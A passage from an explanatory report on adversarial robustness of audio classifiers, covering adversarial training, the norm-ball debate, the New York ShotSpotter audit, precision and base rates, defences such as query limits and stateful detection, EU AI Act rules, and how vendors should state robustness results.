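|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | None | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| AudioProtoPNet | None | 0.03 | 0.38 |
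| ConvNeXt | Internal representation | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| AudioProtoPNet | Internal representation | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| ConvNeXt | Classification error | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| AudioProtoPNet | Classification error | 0.15 | 0.42 |

Across these six models, precision in the field never falls as robustness rises. The largest gain, from 0.25 to 0.32, came on a collection with heavy background noise and overlapping calls. On another collection, where ordinary training already reached 0.68, adversarial training added at most 0.01. ConvNeXt's precision fell from 0.24 to 0.23 on one collection with each kind of adversarial training, and from 0.46 to 0.43 on another when the perturbations disrupted the internal representation.

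Robustness may not have caused the improvement, however. The adversarial training also perturbed the network's weights, which the ordinary training did not. On the collection that Heinrich and colleagues used to choose ε, ConvNeXt's precision rose from 0.47 to about 0.54 when the training attacks targeted the internal representation, and it did so at every ε they tried, from 0.001 to 0.2. At 0.001, this type of attack barely affects even an ordinarily trained network, so learning to resist it can hardly explain a gain of that size. The weight perturbations probably contributed much of the gain.

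At ε = 0.05 and above, all six networks had robustness scores below 0.01, so a network can become more reliable outdoors and still fail almost completely against a deliberate attack. Heinrich and colleagues report that the gains tended to be larger where field and training recordings differed more, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.43 for the two kinds of training. With seven collections, neither correlation is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

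Other studies found less benefit or a loss. Heinrich and colleagues cite several in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered data, particularly when training data was plentiful. In the largest comparison, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often carried over little or not at all to new photographs. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) found that adversarial training made image classifiers more robust to fine-grained noise but less robust to broad changes such as fog and reduced contrast, which may explain that result.

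A new microphone or a volume change is also a broad change, so the same trade-off could occur in audio, but none of these studies tested that. On this evidence, a robustness figure may help to rank closely related models trained in different ways. It is a poor predictor of a particular product's error rate in a particular place, and testing the product on a few hundred recordings from that place would be much more informative.

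### The dispute over norm balls

Norm balls are disputed as a model of deliberate attacks as well as of accidental changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that most papers on defences studied an abstract game with no clear connection to a real security problem. In that game, the attacker receives an input and may make only tiny changes to it. Real attackers can often choose their own input or change it a great deal.

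Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they have to preserve. Some must make changes that people cannot notice. Others only have to preserve the content, as when someone uploads a pirated song that listeners should still enjoy. Others can submit anything that does not arouse suspicion, or anything at all. These last attackers can try ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. If a detector misses 5% of synthetic voices, a fraudster needs about 20 unmodified synthetic recordings on average to get one past it, even if no change within the norm bound could alter the detector's decisions.

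Several attacks on audio systems fall outside the ball. Room reverberation got synthetic speech past TruMix, and Torp and colleagues made new recordings instead of altering old ones. Abdullah and colleagues distorted spoken commands until they sounded like noise to people, while speech recognisers still transcribed them correctly. The distortions kept the features that the recognisers use, and the attack worked against all 12 systems tested, including seven commercial ones, without any knowledge of the models. A limit on perturbation size would be irrelevant here because the attacker wants people to hear a large change.

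The usual reply, that robustness in a norm ball is a necessary minimum, is correct as long as the attacker can make every change in the ball and none of them alters the correct label. Under those conditions, a classifier that fails in a small ball also fails against any more powerful attacker, who can make the same small changes. The first condition fails if the perturbation is too small to survive in a 16-bit file, and the second fails once ε is large enough to erase a distant gunshot.

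Even where the reply holds, a classifier's failure in the ball suggests that stronger attackers would also succeed, but its success there gives the deployer almost no evidence about them. If nobody has a reason to attack a classifier, robustness in the ball is not a minimum requirement for it. Dettmer and colleagues point out that most applications outside security do not expect an attacker, and they use adversarial filters to measure robustness.

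Another defence of norm balls is that they allow comparison. Two teams that agree on a test set, a norm and an epsilon are testing the same claim, which is why Croce and colleagues' RobustBench can rank image classifiers. Whether a change to a recording sounds plausible is much harder to standardise. audEERING's microphone test uses a limit of 0.05 for counting a prediction as unchanged and a pass mark of 80%, but 0.1 and 70% would also have been reasonable.

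This is a good argument for using norm balls to compare defences in research, but it doesn't show that they describe attackers well, and a precise answer to the wrong question can easily mislead a buyer. The filter study suggests a compromise. It keeps the exact definition of a norm ball but applies it to something that varies in ordinary use. A tester could do the same with volume, delay or reverberation, and state each limit in decibels or milliseconds.

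### Gunshot alerts in New York

The most direct evidence of reliability comes from a system in use. New York City's police department (NYPD) uses ShotSpotter, a network of more than 2,000 microphones that detects and locates gunfire. Software classifies each loud sound, and an employee of the vendor then has less than a minute to confirm or change the result. The police receive an alert only if the employee decides the sound was a gunshot. An error rate for the alerts therefore describes the software and the reviewers together.

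The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, which appeared in 2024, examined what officers found when they responded. In June 2023 they responded to 940 alerts:

| Finding at the scene | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| No evidence either way | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, for example firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

Over the eight months in the sample, between 8% and 20% of alerts led to a confirmed shooting. In June 2023, officers spent about 427 hours on alerts that they could not confirm. However, they reached the scene 1 minute 38 seconds faster after alerts than after emergency calls about outdoor gunfire.

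The NYPD reasonably objects that confirmed shootings are the wrong measure. Someone can fire a gun and leave no casing, victim or witness, and the department does not record whether later evidence confirms an alert. In ASIS International's *NYPD Officers Responding Unconfirmed Gunshots*, a spokesperson for the vendor gives an accuracy rate of 97% across all its police customers. Most of the gap between that figure and the confirmed share may come from how unconfirmed alerts are counted. If only the 47 unfounded alerts count as errors, 95% of the June alerts were correct. The share of alerts that were real gunshots could be anywhere between 13% and 95%, and the city does not collect the data that would narrow this range.

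The contract uses another measure, which ignores false alarms:

performance = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings classified as something else).

The contract's target is 90%. In February 2022, the system sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and misclassified 5, which gives 78% under the contract formula (105 out of 135). The formula counts every alert as a success, whether or not anyone fired a gun, so another 165 false alerts would have raised the figure to 90% (270 out of 300). If 20% of the 105 alerts were for real shootings, which is the highest rate in the audit, the system caught 21 shootings and failed to report 30, a detection rate of 41%.

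The New York City Comptroller found that the available data did not support renewing the city's ShotSpotter contract. The office sent a renewal back in February 2025 because of procedural flaws and said that the audit was not a factor (New York City Comptroller, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, 2025). Other cities still buy gunshot detection, although Buchanan (2026) reports in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* that there is limited data to show that it works.

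### Why precision depends on the street

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on how common gunshots are among all the loud sounds that the microphones pick up, which is the base rate. Let G be the number of gunshots and N the number of other bangs. If the system detects a share D of the gunshots and raises a false alarm for a share F of the other bangs, then

precision = D·G / (D·G + F·N).

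Suppose D is 90% and F is 0.6%. The counts below are invented, but the second row gives the same precision as the confirmed share in June 2023:

| Setting | Gunshots | Other bangs | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 6 | 99.3% |
| City, ordinary month | 100 | 100,000 | 90 | 600 | 13.0% |
| Same city, month with fireworks | 100 | 400,000 | 90 | 2,400 | 3.6% |
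| Same city, far fewer shootings | 10 | 100,000 | 9 | 600 | 1.5% |

The classifier is the same in every row. It looks nearly perfect on the balanced test set, but in the city about seven out of eight alerts are false, and precision falls further if shootings become rarer. F may also change in the field, because a new street has different microphones, echoes and noises.

A norm-ball result contains none of these counts. If a tester proved that no label in the balanced test set changes anywhere within the ball, the precision in every row would stay the same. The same would be true if HopSkipJump could change every label by moving each audio sample one step, as long as nobody carried out the attack. Even a real attack might barely change precision. An attacker who used an adversarial recording to trigger one false alarm a day would add 30 false alerts to the 600 in an ordinary month, and precision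 would fall from 13.0% to 12.5%.

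## Reducing the weakness and stating it to deployers

How much a HopSkipJump result should worry a deployer depends on who can submit audio, how often, what output they see, what they gain from a wrong label, and who checks the classifier's answer. A cloned voice that passes as real can let a thief empty a bank account, while one false alarm a day barely changes the precision of a city's gunshot alerts.

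| | Wildlife recorder | Public detector of synthetic speech | City gunshot alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit sound | Whatever is near the microphone | Anyone, as files | Anyone near a microphone, through the air |
| How often | Constantly, but nobody is trying | As often as the service allows | A few times before people notice |
| What they see | Nothing | The label, within seconds | Whether the police come |
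| Gain from a wrong label | Almost none | A cloned voice passes as real | A false alarm or an unreported shot |
| Who checks | A biologist, later | Often nobody | A reviewer, then officers |

Failure under HopSkipJump should not affect the decision to deploy the wildlife recorder. Nobody sends it files, and nobody gains when it confuses two warblers. The deployer should spend the testing budget on wind, rain and the local species. (A recorder that listens for poachers' guns does have an adversary, so it belongs with the alarms.)

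If the public detector fails, that should rule out any design that approves a payment or accepts a recording as genuine based on the label alone. Deployers can still use the detector to catch people who make no effort to evade it.

An attacker trying to fool the gunshot alarm from the street gets one slow answer per attempt and can't make thousands of attempts. Failure under HopSkipJump therefore matters mainly if the attacker can prepare a sound in advance using the same classifier elsewhere, for example because the model is public or the vendor offers trial accounts. The sound still has to work when played in the street, where few of the perturbations that Torp and colleagues tested did. Playing a recording of a real gunshot is much easier, so the deployer should test that first.

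The little evidence from real attacks also suggests that attackers use simple methods. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passes uncertain cases to analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images instead of running an optimisation. The sample leaves out any attack that made the detector confidently wrong, so it may miss more sophisticated attacks.

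### Training on altered recordings

Adversarial training is the main way to make the classifier itself harder to fool. At each step, the developer attacks the current network and then adjusts it to give the altered recordings their correct labels. In symbols, the developer looks for parameters θ that minimise the average over the training clips (x, y) of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y).

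The attack handles the maximum, and ordinary training handles the average. An attack of ten gradient steps makes training about eleven times as expensive.

Lu and colleagues adapted the method to sound in *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers*, as part of a project on recognising ship sounds. They limit each perturbation by its SNR, which amounts to giving every clip its own L2 limit:

ε(x) = ‖x‖₂ · 10^(−SNR/20).

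At an SNR of 40 dB, a ten-second clip at −20 dBFS has a perturbation limit of about 13,100 steps of the 16-bit scale, and one at −40 dBFS has a limit of 1,310. If the developer used 13,100 for both, they would train the network on quiet clips with perturbations ten times too large, at an SNR of 20 dB. The SNR also provides a common scale for comparing perturbations made under different norms.

Lu and colleagues created the perturbations with APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step length. It begins with long steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step length and returns to the best point so far. The choice of attack matters because a network trained against a weak attack may learn to resist only weak attacks. They report that the trained classifiers withstood adversarial attacks without losing accuracy on unaltered recordings.

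They also adapted CutMix, an image method that pastes a patch of one picture into another and splits the label between them in proportion to area. The audio version cuts and mixes two clips. Combined with adversarial training, it improved robustness on UrbanSound8K, a dataset of city sounds. A likely reason is that adversarial training tends to overfit small datasets, and mixing gives the network more varied examples.

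Keeping full accuracy after adversarial training would be unusual. NIST describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent, and *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (2020) found that the training lowered accuracy, though attacks then required larger perturbations. The two audio results may differ because of perturbation size, since training against very small perturbations usually lowers accuracy only slightly. A vendor who uses adversarial training should therefore report accuracy with and without it, on the same recordings.

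*SHIELD* (2025), a later paper on detecting fake audio, describes F-SAT, which trains mainly against changes at high frequencies, where attackers often make them. F-SAT improved accuracy on both unaltered and adversarial recordings. But an attacker who knows about this emphasis could target lower frequencies, so tests of such a detector should include attacks across the whole spectrum. Stronger attacks remain a problem for every version of adversarial training. For example, the adversarially trained bird-sound networks of Heinrich and colleagues did better in the field but still failed almost completely once the perturbations grew.

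*Proteus* (2026) extends the idea to ordinary audio processing. It searches for chains of effects that make a synthetic-speech detector fail while keeping the recording above a quality limit. It tries short chains systematically, and a proposed extension would learn which effect to try next in longer ones. The developers then retrain the detector with the harmful effects. They need to test it on effects they left out of retraining, because good results on the same chains may not carry over to others.

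Another approach is to clean each recording before classifying it. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) does this with diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise in small steps. An attacker who queries the whole service also attacks the cleaning step, so a tester has to include it. NIST cites a team that defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each one. It is therefore useful to ask a vendor whether anyone has attacked the defended product with a method designed to defeat its particular defence.

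### Hiding scores and limiting queries

Hiding the scores does not stop a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump, though it rules out some faster methods.

A limit on queries does slow HopSkipJump down. The MixedTruth results on the TruMix detector give a rough idea of the cost. Dividing the number of queries per recording by the share of valid evasions gives the average number of queries behind each success:

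| Queries per recording | Valid evasions | Queries per valid evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13% | 77,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.25% | 19,000 |
| 5,000 | 9.75% | 51,000 |

The cheapest of these three plans is to give up on each recording after 1,000 queries and try another. At a hypothetical price of one cent per query, a valid evasion would cost about $190. If each account were limited to 100 queries a day, this would take 190 days with one account, but an attacker with 190 accounts could finish in a day. How much the limit helps therefore depends on how well the deployer checks who opens an account.

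Delaying the answers also helps, though a delay is practical for a moderation queue and not for a gunshot alarm. The attacker can submit probes in a batch, but in the published algorithm each step of a binary search has to wait for the previous answer. For a ten-second clip, 11 iterations of the attack take about 330 rounds of queries. If each answer arrived after an hour, the attack would last about two weeks, although an attacker could shorten this by testing many points in each binary search at once.

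Neither measure protects against attacks that need few queries or none. The reverberation of a large room got 22.4% of recordings past TruMix, so an attacker would need four or five submissions on average to get the label they want. If the model is public, the attacker can run every query on their own copy.

### Spotting an attack in progress

A service can also look for the attack's queries, which resemble each other far more than ordinary uploads do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries for this purpose. In the usual design, as described in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), the service reduces each query to a short list of features, compares these with the features of every stored query, and rejects the query or bans the account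 if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

HopSkipJump with its published probe length would be easy to catch this way. In the ten-second example used earlier, saving a probe as a 16-bit file leaves all but about 30 of the 160,000 samples unchanged. If the service cut each file into 1,000 pieces and fingerprinted each one, two probes from the same batch would share at least about 940 fingerprints. Longer probes change nearly every sample slightly, so the service would have to round the samples coarsely first, which also makes unrelated recordings match more often.

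The 2019 design examines each account's queries separately. *Blacklight* (2020) found that this design detected only a small share of an attack's queries, so an attacker with several accounts could evade it. The paper's own defense computes fingerprints from overlapping segments of each input and compares them across all accounts. In tests on images, it reduced the success rate of some leading attacks to 0%.

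Researchers have since evaded both detectors. Chen, Carlini and Wagner presented attacks on their own kind of defence in the same paper. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that attackers can adapt their queries to stay below a similarity threshold, and proposes judging the whole history of queries together instead of comparing them in pairs.

False matches limit how strict the threshold can be. Suppose two unrelated recordings have a one-in-a-million chance of matching. A new upload then has a 9.5% chance of at least one false match against 100,000 stored recordings, and a 63% chance against a million. Real uploads are also often related. Thousands of people may submit the same viral clip, and a microphone in an empty room produces hours of nearly identical hum.

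*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) instead looks at how often the classifier's two highest scores are nearly equal. The service can check this even when it hides the scores from customers, and flag accounts with many such queries. Most of HopSkipJump's queries produce near-ties because the attack works at the decision boundary. Recordings of an empty room would not raise suspicion unless their top two scores were also close. However, a customer who records storms may be flagged for repeatedly sending clips that are half rain and half thunder, and an attacker can again spread the queries over several accounts.

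### "Unknown" answers and human review

Returning "unknown" near the decision boundary makes a particular wrong label harder to get, but an attacker who only wants to suppress the right label may be satisfied with "unknown". Suppose the toy classifier from the start, which adds up four samples and returns "silence" for sums of 1,020 or more, is changed to return "unknown" from 1,010 up to 1,030 and "silence" only from 1,030. The original input adds up to 1,000, so the minimum L2 distance to "silence" rises from 10 to 15, but the distance to "unknown" is only 5.

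An "unknown" answer therefore helps only if the deployer treats it as a reason to look more closely. A payment system could hold the transfer, and an alarm could pass the sound to a person. If the alarm stays silent after an "unknown" answer, the attacker's task becomes easier. HopSkipJump can still search for an input labeled "silence" in this example, because a boundary remains between "silence" and all other answers.

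The deployer also has to count the "unknown" answers on ordinary recordings, since each one takes up a reviewer's time. In the phishing case, 98% of the uncertain inputs were not adversarial. An attacker who wants to exhaust the reviewers can produce recordings that get an "unknown" answer with little effort.

Human review works best when people can judge the sound without relying on the classifier. Most people can hear that a sound labelled "gunshot" is a slammed door. A good voice clone is much harder to recognise by ear, so the reviewer needs another check, such as calling the supposed speaker back on a known number.

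Reviewers also have to check recordings that raised no alarm. If they check only the alarms, they can remove false ones but never find a gunshot that the classifier labelled as fireworks. Checking a random 1% of the recordings without alarms would help to estimate the rate of misses, but it would rarely catch an attacker in time. The chance that a reviewer had heard at least one hidden shot would reach 50% only after 69 shots.

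### What the rules require in late 2026

The EU's AI Act is the main law that will require suppliers to disclose robustness, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 15 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (Annex I).

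A system already on the market before its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Systems that recognise emotions from a voice are on the high-risk list. A birdsong recorder is almost certainly not high-risk, but a gunshot alarm that sends out police may be, because the list includes systems for dispatching emergency services.

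Under Article 13, the supplier must give deployers instructions for use that include the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it has tested, and any known circumstances that could lower them.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in its surroundings. A separate paragraph requires resilience against people who try to manipulate the system, including measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes non-adversarial from adversarial robustness. A microphone test is therefore evidence for the paragraph on errors and faults, and a HopSkipJump test is evidence for the paragraph on manipulation. Article 15 sets no norm, epsilon or pass mark, so a supplier could satisfy its wording with very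 different tests.

In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is still the current edition in December 2026. It sets no reporting duties, but it gives vendors and buyers a shared vocabulary. For example, a vendor can refer to black-box evasion, the class that includes HopSkipJump, as NISTAML.025.

Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029, the international standard on neural network robustness, is a technical report that surveys methods for assessing robustness (ISO, 2021). Part 2 is a full standard on formal methods, which prove robustness mathematically (ISO, 2023). Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in June 2026, when ISO listed the voting on it as closed.

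Of these documents, the draft of Part 3 (ISO, 2025) comes closest to a testing procedure. An organisation would have to describe where it intends to use the system, list the disturbances it expects there, and set and justify pass marks before testing. It would have to test disturbances separately and in meaningful combinations, then repeat the assessment during use. If the system's safety depends on handing over to an operator, the organisation can test whether the system detects when to hand over.

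For adversarial robustness, the draft suggests measuring the error rate under a fixed maximum perturbation. IBM's table instead lists the distance at which each share of the answers changed, but a buyer can convert between the two at the listed values. A pass mark alone would not show that a stronger attack could raise the error rate.

### What a robustness statement must contain

Another tester needs the full list of settings given earlier. A deployer needs a page that connects the result to a decision:

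- **Version and date:** the exact model and processing steps, the date of the test, and which updates would require a new one.
- **Inputs:** the number of recordings, their source, length and format, and the accuracy before the attack.
- **Norm and units:** L2 or L-infinity, the amplitude scale, and the same limit in decibels.
- **Epsilon:** the largest change allowed, with the reason for choosing it and confirmation that the tester chose it beforehand.
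- **Attack and budget:** each attack, what it could see, and its number of queries or steps and starting points.
- **Success criterion:** the wrong decision that the attacker had to cause, including the treatment of "unknown".
- **Result:** counts as well as percentages, with a warning that stronger attacks may do more damage.
- **Audibility:** whether listeners noticed the changes, including in quiet recordings.
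- **Tests outside the ball:** results with other microphones, rooms, codecs and volumes, and with entirely new recordings.
- **Consequence:** which decisions the label should not settle alone.

### IBM's sentence, rewritten

In the GovAI Coalition's example, IBM calls its classifier "not robust" to HopSkipJump under both norms. Here is that claim in a form a deployer could act on, with the facts to request from the vendor in capitals.

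> Someone who can alter a sound file and submit it repeatedly can change this classifier's answer, using only the labels it returns. IBM ran the HopSkipJump attack on version [missing] of the model on [date missing], using [number missing] recordings from [source missing], with a sampling rate of [missing] and up to [number missing] queries per recording. The attack was [targeted or untargeted, missing]. An answer counted as changed when [rule missing]. The attack changed the answer on a tenth of the recordings with an L2 distance of 1,496.6 or less, and on half with 11,538.6 or less. For L-infinity, the distances were 7.53 and 502.8. The unit is [missing]. If it is one step of the 16-bit scale, the median L2 change is about as loud as a faint hiss at −61 dBFS. [Listening test missing.] [Check of saved files missing.] A longer search might change more answers with smaller alterations. [Results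 with other microphones, rooms and background noise missing.] The label alone is not reliable enough to act on where someone can alter the file and could gain from a wrong answer.

IBM set no epsilon, so the rewritten statement gives distances and makes no claim about a limit. The warning at the end applies whatever the vendor supplies, but how urgent it is depends on the missing facts, especially the rule for what counts as a changed answer and the number of queries.

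A vendor that ran the test should be able to fill most of the gaps from its records. If it can't, the deployer should ask for a new test, or run one itself if the model is public, as IBM's model is.

### An honest positive claim

A vendor with a good result has the opposite temptation, which is to shorten it to "robust to HopSkipJump". The following statement describes an invented detector of synthetic speech, with invented numbers:

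> Version 4.2 flags 380 of 400 synthetic recordings (95%) and wrongly flags 8 of 400 real ones (2%). All are five-second telephone recordings, saved as 16-bit files at 16 kHz, and the synthetic ones come from 20 voice generators. On 10 November 2026, testers altered the synthetic recordings to try to make them pass as real, limiting the L2 size of each change to an SNR of 50 dB or higher. They had set this limit in June as one at which customers would be unlikely to notice a change. For a recording at −20 dBFS, it allows an RMS change of about 10 steps of the 16-bit scale. An answer of "unknown" did not count as a success, because it holds the call for review. The testers used APGD with full access to the model (100 steps, five starts) and HopSkipJump with labels only (25,000 queries for each of five starts), then saved and reclassified every altered file. The detector still did not label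 340 of the 400 recordings (85%) as "real", though stronger attacks may lower this figure. Listeners told altered recordings from originals in 162 of 300 trials, where guessing would give about 150. With the reverberation of a large room, the detector flagged 312 of the 400 (78%). It flagged 71 of 100 recordings from two voice generators that were not in its training data. A "real" label should not be the only reason to approve a payment.

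Suppose APGD succeeded on 38 recordings and HopSkipJump on 12, two of which APGD had missed. Together they succeeded on 40, which gives the 85%. A vendor who ran only HopSkipJump could have reported 92% for the same detector and described the test accurately. To claim that robust accuracy is at least 85%, the vendor would need certificates, which for audio usually cover much smaller changes.

The detector scores higher under the attacks than on either of the simpler tests. A bank that reads the whole statement would probably worry more about new voice generators than about HopSkipJump, and it could ask how quickly the vendor adds new generators to the training data.

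Each model update can make such a statement obsolete. In the GovAI Coalition's completed example, the fictitious vendor updates its model every year, and customers who refuse the update have to stop using the system. A deployer with those terms should have the contract require that the test be repeated after each update, on the same recordings and on some from new sources.
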